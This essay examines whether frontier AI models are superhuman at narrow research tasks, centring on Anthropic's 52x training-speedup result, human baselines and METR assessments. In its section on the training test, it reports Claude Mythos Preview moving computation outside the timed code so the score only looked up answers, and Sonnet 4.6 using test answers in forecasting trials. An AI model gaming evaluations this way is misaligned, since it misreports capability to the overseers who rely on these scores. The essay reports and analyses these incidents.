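# Is Frontier AI Superhuman at Narrow Research Tasks? The Evidence For and Against

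## What the claim says and what "superhuman" can mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them also use them for AI research, to write code, run experiments and speed up the software that trains other models. To measure how well the models do this work, the companies and outside evaluators give them research tasks and compare the results with what people achieve. The models now score far above the people on some of these tasks, and some developers have begun to call such results "superhuman".

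A prominent case is *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. They wrote that Claude had gone "from super helpful to superhuman in under a year" at one part of research, "optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment". Their evidence is a test in which Claude made the training code of a small AI model run about 52 times as fast. They did not call Claude a superhuman researcher, and they wrote that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals. Anthropic had a commercial interest in how readers took these claims. The company had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing only the week before, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*.

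This narrow claim is also much weaker than a claim of superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves that term for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all domains, so it excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

### Which part of a research project the claim covers

A hypothetical project helps show which part of research the claim is about. A team wants to know whether a small language model learns better when its training text is ordered from easy to hard. The project has six steps, although in practice researchers go back and forth between them.

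| Step | In the invented project | Does the "superhuman" claim cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Pick the order of the text as worth studying, ahead of a dozen other ideas | No |
| Design an experiment | Train three models on sorted text and three on shuffled text, and pick a test to compare them | No |
| Build it | Write the code that sorts, trains and scores | No. Anthropic makes a weaker claim here |
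| Optimise it | Cut each training run from ten hours to one without spoiling the result | Yes |
| Interpret it | Judge whether a one-point difference is real or chance | No |
| Decide what comes next | Drop the idea, repeat it, or try it on a bigger model | No |

The weaker claim about building is that Claude can "match or outperform skilled humans" at executing a well-specified experiment. Performance also varies across building tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which AI systems succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

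Anthropic divides the work more coarsely, into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding what to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). The essay also describes three stages that its employees progress through. Newcomers carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced people receive a goal and find their own method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. By Anthropic's account, Claude has reached the middle stage in engineering, since people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. The final stage requires research judgement, meaning the ability to decide which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, which results to trust and when to stop.

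The claim covers only some optimisation, because the test behind it is a bounded task, meaning research work whose goal, starting point, limits and measure of success are fixed before it begins. Claude received working code and checks that would catch a faulty rewrite, and was scored on how fast its code ran. In the invented project, somebody would first have to notice that the training runs were too slow, decide that speeding them up was worth the effort, and write the checks.

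### Better than whom, and in how much time

The meaning of "superhuman" depends on the human baseline, which is the result that people with a stated level of skill reach on the same task in a stated amount of time. People use four standards for this baseline.

- **Typical expert:** better than a typical skilled person in equal time.
- **Top expert:** better than the best person in equal time.
- **Unlimited time:** better than the best person who may work for as long as they like.
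- **Public record:** better than anything anyone has published.

Suppose the task is to make a piece of code faster. The score is the speedup, which is the original running time divided by the new one, so 4x means the code runs in a quarter of the time. In this invented example, a model works for eight hours and reaches 20x.

| Standard | Who set the score to beat | Score to beat | Does the model's 20x pass? |
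|---|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | The median of fifty engineers, eight hours each | 5x | Yes |
| Top expert | The best of the same fifty, eight hours | 12x | Yes |
| Unlimited time | The same engineer after six weeks | 30x | No |
| Public record | Several teams building on each other's work for three years | 45x | No |

Reports that this model is superhuman and reports that people still beat it could both be accurate, because they can use different standards. The relevant standard depends on the question. A manager who wants to hand over a routine job needs to compare the model with a typical expert, while someone asking whether it adds to what the field already knows needs to compare it with the public record.

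The last two standards are hard to apply. We can observe a person's best result so far, but not the best they could do in unlimited time. And a company's private test has no public record for a model to beat, so a high score on it may be impressive but cannot show that the model found something new to the world.

Researchers have drawn similar distinctions before, mostly without specifying how long the humans have to work. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term that could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or humanity's collective ability. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a classification from Google DeepMind, ranks systems by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A system at the 50th percentile is "Competent", one at the 90th is "Expert", one at the 99th is "Exceptional", and only one that outperforms 100%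 of humans is "Superhuman". The time allowed matters a great deal on research tasks, because people keep improving their results for days or weeks.

By these standards, the evidence in Anthropic's essay is weaker than the word "superhuman" implies. Anthropic compares Claude with "a skilled human researcher" who has four to eight hours, which is the typical-expert standard. The margin is so wide that Claude would probably also beat the best person in a working day, but this is an inference, because the essay gives no score for such a person. It also gives no score for a person with weeks.

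A hiring test at the same company shows how whether a model counts as superhuman can depend on the standard. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home exercise in which job candidates speed up code for a simulated AI chip. More than 1,000 people have taken it. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit, but the strongest candidates still stood out. Hume then made the exercise harder and cut the limit to two hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within that limit. With unlimited time, however, the fastest human solution was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced, even when Claude had many hours of computing. This last result may no longer hold, because Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

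Hume also mentions that the person whose two-hour score Opus 4.5 matched had made heavy use of an earlier Claude model. *Levels of AGI* leaves open whether human baselines should allow AI tools, and suggests that the answer may depend on the task. For research in 2026, a person with AI help is the more realistic baseline, but that person's score does not measure unaided human skill.

"Superhuman" can mean almost nothing when the human baseline is weak. For years, researchers scored AI on Atari video games using a scale where random play is 0% and a standard human baseline is 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that the baseline player was a beginner. Rainbow, a well-known AI system of the time, had a median score of about 200% on this scale, far below the median of about 4,400% for human world records.

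The choice of people can distort a comparison in other ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) rightly recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions and tools. It also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a study of general mental abilities, but on a task such as writing code for AI chips, most of the people in it would produce nothing that runs, so almost any working program would count as superhuman.

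Readers often cannot tell which baseline they are looking at. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. The same list would work for research tasks if it also included the time allowed.

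Some researchers would drop human baselines altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that systems which optimise well-defined objectives can surpass people without imitating them, and that human baselines tie evaluation to human tasks and limits. This may well be sound advice for building better optimisers, but assessing whether a model can take over work that researchers now do requires measuring how well the researchers do it.

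### Speed, cost and quality

Writers use "superhuman" for three different advantages, and a model can have one without the others. The first is speed. Anthropic reports that a fault crashed tens of thousands of training jobs and that Claude traced it to a single setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two to three days. A competent engineer would eventually have found the same fix.

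Cost is a separate matter. Favaro and Clark write that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still requires computing. Whether a model is cheaper than a salaried researcher depends on how much computing it uses. One way for a model to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is to be able to replace the company's whole research staff at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

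Quality is how good the result is, regardless of what it took to produce. The same essay makes a more modest claim about the quality of ordinary code. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025, and the essay describes the two as roughly equal by mid-2026.

In a speedup test, a 52x result means that the finished code runs 52 times as fast as the code Claude started from, not that Claude worked 52 times as fast as a person. The figure measures the quality of the result and does not include how long Claude took or how much computing it used. The phrase "equal time" also leaves something out, because a model can make many attempts in parallel during two hours on the clock and a person cannot.

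### Terms for reading the results

The systems in these tests are mostly **agents**, which are language models that can run code and use tools over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent works inside a **harness**, the software that gives the model its tools, memory, repeated attempts and computing budget. The harness can determine the outcome, so a score reflects both the model and its harness. On the recruitment exercise, where a lower count of processor cycles is better, Hume reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in a casual session, about the same as the best human result in two hours. In a harness built to use more computing, the same model reached 1,579 cycles after two hours and 1,487 after 11.5 hours.

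Many of the tasks involve **kernels**, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. Training a model repeats a few such operations an enormous number of times, so companies pay specialists to make them faster.

**Headroom** is how much the starting code or method can be improved. If the starting code wastes nine-tenths of its time, anyone who removes the waste makes it 10 times faster, but a 5% gain may be a real achievement on code that experts have optimized for years. Anthropic warns in a footnote that its speedup multiple depends heavily on headroom and doesn't measure how much faster real training would run.

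A **scoring exploit** raises the measured score without doing what the task was meant to test. Burden imagines a system that cannot judge the tone of a film review, but identifies the film, looks up its average rating online and answers from that. Similarly, a program in a speed test could recognise the test input and return a stored answer.

**Contamination** is the presence of a task's solution, or very similar ones, in a model's training data. Hume suspected something like this when Claude Opus 4.5 solved one replacement exercise, which involved rearranging data in a chip's memory. Hume thought Claude had plenty of examples to learn from because engineers on many platforms had struggled with the same problem. When Hume switched to puzzles in a deliberately strange programming language, the model failed the first one.

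**Best-of-k** means the best result among k attempts, not the average. The two can differ greatly. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will solve it at least once in thirty independent tries about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). In one table of the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model on its abilities, risks and safeguards) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gives the best speedup for a kernel task but the average over roughly thirty trials for the training task. The choice can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged well below the older Opus 4.7 on the training task because it tended to stop early, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's.

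## Three views of the evidence and where they part

Critics of Anthropic's claim mostly dispute what produced the measured speedup and how much of research it represents, rather than the speedup itself. Three arguments cover most of the debate, and a person can consistently accept parts of more than one.

### Superhuman, and important

Anthropic makes this case in its June essay. The argument runs roughly as follows.

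1. On bounded tasks with a score, Claude already does better than skilled people.
2. Most progress in AI is incremental. Ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
3. Claude is very good at this incremental kind of work.
4. The pace of research depends mostly on how many experiments a team can run and how soon the results come back.

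Automating the incremental work would therefore greatly speed up AI development, even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. The essay cites Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that machines are taking over the perspiration. People would spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets direction, and each person would steer far more work than before.

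The third premise is the weakest, because the speed test is a bounded task, unlike much incremental work. Anthropic has better evidence for this premise, such as Claude's diagnosis of the crashed training jobs and its rising success rate on open-ended coding problems (which another copy of Claude graded). So the claim that all this matters a great deal depends less on the 52x result than on looser evidence about everyday engineering.

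METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has given some outside support to the conclusion. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as a sign that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors. But faster progress at a company is not evidence that its models outperform people at any particular step, because models that gave every employee moderately good help could have the same effect.

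### Faster, not better

The parts of this argument come from different writers, and it is strongest when put together.

1. Where a test has a human score at all, that score usually comes from people who had a day or a week, and people keep improving their results for longer than that.
2. The starting code often leaves a lot to find, and well-known techniques are enough to find much of it.
3. A model can make hundreds of attempts while a person makes a few, and its developer may report only the best one.
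4. When people get bigger budgets, or the starting code is already highly optimised, the model's lead shrinks or disappears.

On this view, models are quicker and cheaper than people but no better than the best of them.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives the fourth premise a mathematical form. It treats the possible improvements to a program as apples on a tree. People pick slowly but can reach every apple, while agents pick quickly but can reach only a share λ of them. A team that spends an amount x on agents alone finds a share λ(1 − e⁻ᵃˣ) of the improvements, and a team that spends x on people alone finds a share 1 − e⁻ʰˣ, where a and h are the rates at which agents and people pick.

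Suppose agents can find half of the possible improvements, and find those ten times as fast per dollar as humans do (in invented numbers, a = 1 and h = 0.1 per $1,000).

| Money spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 50% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 86% |

People overtake the agents at a budget of about $6,900. By then, running the agents for longer adds almost nothing because they have already done what they can. With these numbers, the best plan is to spend about the first $2,200 on agents and the rest on people.

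The model assumes that agents have a ceiling, so it is not evidence for one. Some evidence comes from METR (2026), which reports that agents beat people at low budgets and lose to them at high ones. METR found the same pattern in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The AI models in that comparison already have stronger successors, and METR expects the pattern to stop holding at some point.

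Cunningham and Shetty's argument also only partly supports the phrase "not better than the best people". In their model, an agent that starts from the best human code can still improve it by finding easy gains that the experts missed. Agents could still be important in their account, because progress could become self-sustaining if each generation of models finds enough improvements to extend the reach of the next.

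Noahpinion's blog post *Superintelligence is already here, today* offers a related explanation. It attributes such results to roughly human-level language ability and pattern recognition combined with a computer's speed and memory, and it calls the combination superintelligence. Someone who thinks models are merely faster could accept this explanation and reject the label, so part of this dispute is about terminology.

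### Real, but narrow

The remaining argument accepts the superhuman results and denies that they say much about research.

1. Models do much better on tasks where a program can check the answer than on tasks where it cannot.
2. A program can check whether training code got faster. It cannot check whether a problem was worth choosing or whether a surprising result deserves belief.
3. Those choices are the hard part of research, and they decide whether the rest of a project is worth anything.
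4. Skill at tasks with a score has not so far brought equal skill at the others.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made much of this case in a July keynote at a machine learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He accepts that AI could greatly improve the speed and efficiency of AI systems, because both are easy to verify. But he calls it "glorified hyperparameter search" when an AI proposes many small changes, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work (hyperparameters are the settings researchers choose before training). He predicts that as models do more of the building, people will put more of their effort into evaluation.

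Narayanan and Anthropic disagree about how much of the work is execution, which researchers could measure. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of software engineering, and that the rest is deciding what to build and being accountable for the result. In its essay, Anthropic supposes that setting direction is less than a tenth of the work. Both figures are rough, and Narayanan's is for software engineering rather than research, but they imply very different limits on how much a team gains when models do all the execution.

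Two studies provide evidence for this view. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but human experts faulted the resulting papers for unclear purpose and conclusions that the experiments did not support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's index of general ability.

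Other writers reach a similar conclusion while arguing about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design and build their own successors. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that narrow superintelligence already exists, that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) likewise thinks the process is real but does not expect it to run away.

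### The sceptics, and Anthropic's reply

Most outside reactions to Anthropic's essay were also about self-improvement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who said that the growing share of AI-written code makes the technology look helpful but does not amount to "a great leap". It also quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who had written that the big AI companies were all boarding a "hype train". Neither comment is about the speed test, so neither counts as criticism of that result.

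*RSI Is the New AGI* collects several more reactions. Arun Rao of UCLA expects "a longer journey" than Anthropic does, and Ethan Mollick of Wharton saw some marketing in the essay alongside a lot of sincere belief. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the company Mechanize, pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks". Of the three, only Barnett names a mechanism. If a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, saving its researchers' time helps less. But this objection is weaker when the skill is speeding up training code, because faster code lets a company run more experiments on the same chips.

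Anthropic had anticipated the objection that people still do the most important part of the research. Besides its point about incremental progress, it replies that "research taste" may be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. In Anthropic's own test, newer models proposed a better next step more often than older ones did when a researcher had gone off course, but they seldom improved on a good choice.

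This is a fair reason to doubt that judgement will stay out of reach for good, but a poor guide to when models will acquire it. A reader can grade the explanation of a joke in seconds, but it may take months to see whether a research problem was well chosen, so models get far less feedback to learn from. Anthropic itself acknowledges that scaling up computing and data may never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

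### Four questions that divide them

More data may not settle the argument. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop who made different forecasts also made different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same evidence differently. Asking narrower questions helps. The table extends each argument to some points that its defenders have not addressed directly.

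| Question | Superhuman, and important | Faster, not better | Real, but narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which human, and how much time? | Models stay ahead of the staff who would otherwise do the work | The best people overtake models when they get more time | Models may beat anyone at these tasks, and it changes little |
| Do the gains survive independent checking? | Almost all do | Some turn out to be noise, lucky attempts or scoring exploits | They survive a rerun, but experts often reject the work |
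| Does experiment design belong in the claim? | Increasingly, as models take on more of the process | Only as rapid trial and error | Only when people supply the problem and the score |
| What carries over? | Most of AI development | Neglected code, much more than code that experts have optimised | Other tasks that a program can score |

**Which human, and how much time**

Anthropic's argument requires less than the word "superhuman" suggests, because a company that wants to automate a job only needs a model that meets the standard of a typical expert. The economic case would hold if people needed six weeks to overtake the model, but it would weaken if they needed only days. In METR's contest, which used heavily optimised code, people overtook the best agents within days. The agents' lead ended at a budget of no more than about $3,000, or 20 hours of human labour at the wage METR assumed.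 METR's (2026) survey of ways to measure agents also notes that no such crossing point exists once agents win at every budget. Evaluators can still measure how many times more a person would cost for the same score.

The human side of the comparison is changing too, because an eight-hour human score now depends heavily on which AI assistant the person had. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

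**Whether the gains survive independent checking.** When METR re-measured the code from its contest runs, the apparent gains of two older models vanished, while those of newer models were smaller but still real. This favours the "faster, not better" argument about the size of the gains, but not the suspicion that they are all noise. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests, which favours the "real, but narrow" argument. Outsiders can check much less of the evidence from inside companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

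**Whether experiment design belongs in the claim.** Toner and colleagues class forming hypotheses and designing experiments as work for research scientists, and finding efficiency gains as work for engineers. Anthropic's essay uses "superhuman" only for the engineers' kind of work, but it also describes a safety project in which people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents then designed every experiment and far outscored two human researchers. The disagreement is over whether the agents' work counts as design or as optimisation with more freedom, and a higher score on the same project would not resolve it.

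Tom Reed gives the sharpest warning that gains on benchmarks may not carry over to other work. He describes a "Goodhart Singularity", named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself against benchmarks in an isolated data centre would seem to approach superintelligence, but its gains would not generalise outside. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give more ordinary reasons why benchmark results and outside performance might differ: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

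METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace seems to support the other side, though much of the evidence for it also comes from tasks with clear answers. It is also hard to tell from this finding whether the acceleration is lasting or a series of the one-off jumps that Cunningham and Shetty predict, in which each new model produces the gains it can and then progress stalls. They note that companies release models so often that a series of such jumps would look like smooth progress.

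## The training speed-up test behind the claim

The 52x figure comes from one of six tasks in which Claude has to improve machine-learning code. Anthropic built the tasks as a safety check, so that if a model failed them, the company could be confident the model was not able to speed up AI research by a dangerous amount. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes this task only as "Optimize a CPU-only small language model training implementation." A CPU is a computer's ordinary processor, so the task does not involve the specialised chips on which companies train large models.

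Later documents fill in the procedure.

1. Claude receives working code that trains a small language model, with instructions to make it run as fast as possible.
2. It rewrites some of the code, runs the new version and times it.
3. The new version has to pass a set of correctness checks, which Anthropic fixed in advance.
4. Claude goes back to step 2 and continues until it stops.
5. The score for one trial is the speedup of the fastest version that passed every check.
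6. Anthropic runs about thirty separate trials and averages their scores.

The scoring rule comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are two versions of one model.

### The scores, model by model

The table gives the score that Anthropic first published for each model and the score from June 2026, when it repeated the test on a single type of processor.

| Model | First published score | June 2026 score |
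|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2.99x | 3.95x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 5.5x | 6.55x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16.53x | 16.45x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 34x | 30.75x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 22.33x (corrected) | 35.52x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.91x | 60.81x |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | none | 69.61x |

Anthropic repeated the test because it had found a bug. Earlier runs had used whichever type of processor the machine happened to have, and the type affects training time. The largest correction, 59% for Sonnet 4.6, moved that model from below Opus 4.6 to above it. Small differences between the published scores are therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

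The published record also contains some errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a score of 16.53x, which is Opus 4.5's score, and the company later corrected it to 22.33x. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 34x, but in June the company listed that model's published score as 30.09x. It also listed 42.42x for Mythos Preview in place of 51.91x, and it explained neither change. A post by Anthropic on X dates the first score, of about 3x, to May 2024. The essay correctly dates it to May 2025, when Opus 4 came out.

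The trend still holds whichever set of figures one uses, with Mythos Preview scoring 14 to 17 times as high as Opus 4.

Scoring exploits are a more serious worry. Mythos Preview moved the real computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded trials that its automated checks found invalid, and people reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. These precautions are sensible, but they protect the best score better than the average, because an exploit that the automated checks missed could still raise the score of a trial that nobody reviewed.

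Lucky timing matters much less. Each trial keeps its fastest time, so a model can gain by rerunning the same code until one measurement happens to be fast. Mythos Preview did this in a session of other work at Anthropic, running about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats. It recorded a "new best" of 7.473 microseconds against a typical 7.58, a gain of 1.4%.

### What 52x amounts to

A speedup of k cuts the original running time by a fraction of 1 − 1/k. It can also be expressed as log₂ k, the number of times the speed has doubled. Here is what the scores would mean for a program that originally took ten hours.

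| Speedup | New running time | Share of time saved | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (Opus 4) | 3 hours 20 minutes | 66.7% | 1.6 |
| 4x (the human figure) | 2 hours 30 minutes | 75% | 2 |
| 16.5x (Opus 4.5) | 36 minutes | 93.9% | 4.0 |
| 34x (Opus 4.6) | 18 minutes | 97.1% | 5.1 |
| 52x (Mythos Preview) | 12 minutes | 98.1% | 5.7 |

The multiple makes late gains look bigger than they are for anyone who runs the program once. Going from 34x to 52x raises the multiple by half but shortens the ten-hour job by only about six minutes. The percentage of time saved, however, understates the gain for a team running many experiments. It rises from 75% at 4x to 98.1% at 52x, although the faster code would let the team run 13 times as many experiments on the same machine.

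Counting doublings in speed (2 against 5.7) avoids both problems by treating each doubling as an equal step. But it doesn't account for how hard each step was. The first doubling may come from removing obvious waste and the fifth from redesigning the whole program.

Averaging the multiples also distorts the result, because a few very high scores can pull up the mean. If one trial reached 4x and another reached 100x, the mean would be 52x, but the two finished programs together would take 13% of the original time, a speedup of only 7.7x. The real trials may well be much closer together than this. Still, a trial that scored exactly 52x would save 98.1% of the time, and the average saving across all the trials must be lower than that if their scores varied.

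### Where the human figure comes from

In its system cards, Anthropic describes 4x as the speedup of "a reference expert solution" and says it considers a 4x speedup to represent four to eight hours of human effort. In its essay, it writes more directly that a skilled human researcher "would need four to eight hours to reach 4x", which sounds as if somebody was timed.

The most natural reading is that an expert wrote a faster version of the program, Anthropic measured a 4x speed-up, and the hours are an estimate of how long such work takes. Anthropic does not confirm this, but it does say that its human hours for the kernel task in the same suite are estimates.

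Anthropic has not disclosed how many people attempted the training task, who they were, whether anyone timed them or whether they had help from AI. Neither the essay nor the system cards give a human score for more than eight hours of work on the task. Anthropic's descriptions of the task also omit the starting code, the size of the small model, what the correctness checks test, and how much time and computing power Claude used per trial. Without this information, outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

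Another problem with using a reference solution as a human score is that it may not show how fast a person could make the program. Anthropic needed a pass mark, a level above which it could no longer be sure that a model lacked the relevant skill, and it could set one without finding out a person's limit. The expert may have stopped at 4x because they had run out of ideas, or because 4x was enough.

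The kernel task shows how much the lack of a second human estimate could matter. Anthropic estimates that a person would reach 4x in one hour, 200x in eight hours and 300x in forty. Claude Opus 4.5's best result was 252x, which is 63 times the one-hour figure but only about 1.3 times the eight-hour figure, and below the forty-hour figure. If Anthropic had published only the one-hour estimate, the model would have looked far ahead of people.

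For the training task, Anthropic has published only one data point. Human progress may be much slower there than on the kernel task, and perhaps nobody would get near 52x in a week, but the published evidence is not enough to tell.

### Whether the like-for-like defence succeeds

Anthropic defends the test in the same footnote where it warns about headroom. It argues that the informative part is the like-for-like comparison the test allows between models and with a person.

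The defence works well for comparing models, because they all start from the same code and face the same checks. The rise in scores also remained when Anthropic repeated the test on one type of processor. The main reason for doubt is that the newer models may have been trained on similar tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes an outside assessment by METR, which thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks similar to a different training-speed test. If Anthropic did the same for this test, the newer models are still better at this kind of task, but their scores are weaker evidence of a general gain in research ability.

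The comparison with a person is less reliable. Claude and the expert did start from the same code, so they had the same inefficiencies to remove. But Claude's result is an average over about thirty trials under one procedure, while the human result is a single solution, and the hours it took are approximate. Anthropic also left the human figure at 4x after fixing the processor bug, without saying whether it had timed the expert's code again. A correction as large as Sonnet 4.6's would raise that figure to about 6.4x, so this flaw in the method would hardly affect the outcome.

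In July 2026 Anthropic published a better test of how much headroom matters. Anthropic introduced a harder version of the task that starts from "already-optimized reference code" and gave Claude a neutral prompt.

| Model | Original starting code | Already-optimised starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61x | 8.36x |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.54x | 14.19x |

The speed-up multiple fell sharply, as expected from Anthropic's footnote. The new prompt may explain some of the drop, because Anthropic changed the prompt and the starting code together. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 nearly tied on the original version, but Opus 5 did much better on the harder one, so both models may have been running out of improvements to find on the original.

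The phrase "reference code" suggests that the new starting point is the expert's own 4x solution, although Anthropic doesn't say so. If so, Opus 5 made a person's finished work 14 times faster, which is hard to dismiss as just fixing an inefficient program. But the expert would also have missed at least a 14-fold improvement, which would make the 4x figure a poor guide to what the best people can do. Anthropic lists the same human equivalent, 4x in four to eight hours, beside the harder version, but doesn't report whether anyone attempted that version.

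The like-for-like defence supports the claim that Claude far exceeds what Anthropic expects of a skilled person in a working day. But the human figure of 4x is a pass mark of uncertain origin, so comparing it with Claude's 52x doesn't show that Claude is 13 times better than a skilled person.

### The rest of the suite, and why Anthropic stopped running it

The other five tasks have the same kind of human threshold, each with an estimate of the effort it represents. In the forecasting task, a lower score is better.

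| Task | What Claude has to do | Human threshold | Opus 4.5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Speed up a small program for one operation | 200x (8 hours), 300x (40 hours) | 252x | 431x |
| Time-series forecasting, hard version | Predict later values in a series | Error below 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.71 | 4.51 |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | Build a harness that helps a weaker Claude model at a text task | 0.9 (8 hours) | 0.975 | Not reported |
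| Quadruped control | Train a four-legged robot to move well | 12 (4 hours) | 19.5 | 29.5 |
| Novel compiler | Write a program that translates an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 69% | 85% |

Anthropic reports the best trial rather than the average for most of these tasks. The choice affected the result for Opus 4.5 on the text task, where the best trial passed the threshold but the average did not.

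The harness can also change whether a model appears to outperform a person. On the kernel task, Anthropic measured a 190x speedup for Claude Opus 4.6 with its standard harness and 427x with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that the first result is slightly worse than what a person could achieve in eight hours, and that the second is well beyond what a person could achieve in forty.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the human threshold in two forecasting trials, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the model had used the test answers, which made those passes invalid. Newer models also don't always do better. Opus 5 missed the forecasting threshold that Mythos 5 had passed, and it scored lower than Mythos 5 on the compiler task.

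A second suite, made up partly of scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on, awards partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 and Mythos Preview scored 0.65. Over the same three models, the training speedup rose from about 17x to 52x. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the score is capped at 1 and the speedup is open-ended, but progress looks much less rapid on the second suite.

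In November 2025, Anthropic predicted that models would soon solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can, but would still struggle with much longer projects and with collaboration. By February 2026, it considered most of the automated tests saturated, meaning that they no longer provided useful evidence about what a model could not do. It kept reporting some scores until July so that readers could compare models.

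In September, Anthropic did not run the tests on Mythos 5.1 because, it said, recent models had "crossed the highest human baselines for many of" them. One exception is the compiler test, where neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 reached the threshold. The highest baselines are also modest, since none represents more than an estimated forty hours of work.

A model that failed these tasks would have lacked skills it needed to automate research, but a model can pass them without having all of those skills. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's daily experience with the models, and it judges that the models are not close to replacing its researchers.

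## How the comparison changes with the person, the time and the starting code

Anthropic has only one human figure for its training task, 4x in four to eight hours, which isn't enough to tell how the comparison would change if the person were more skilled or had more time. There is much more human data for the company's hiring test for performance engineers, who make its software run faster. About 1,000 candidates took it over a year and a half, several generations of Claude have attempted it, and since January 2026 anyone can try it with no time limit.

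### How the hiring test works

Hume built the test around a simulation of an AI chip that does not exist, so no candidate could arrive already knowing the machine. The program that candidates have to speed up sends 256 numbers down a tree of stored values. For each number, it repeats these steps 16 times:

1. Read the value stored at the number's current place in the tree.
2. Combine the number with that value and scramble the result using a fixed formula.
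3. Move down to the left if the result is even and to the right if it is odd, or go back to the top after the last level.

The score is the number of clock cycles the simulated chip needs, so lower is better. The starting program does one operation at a time, while the chip can do dozens in each cycle. Most of the early gains come from using that idle capacity.

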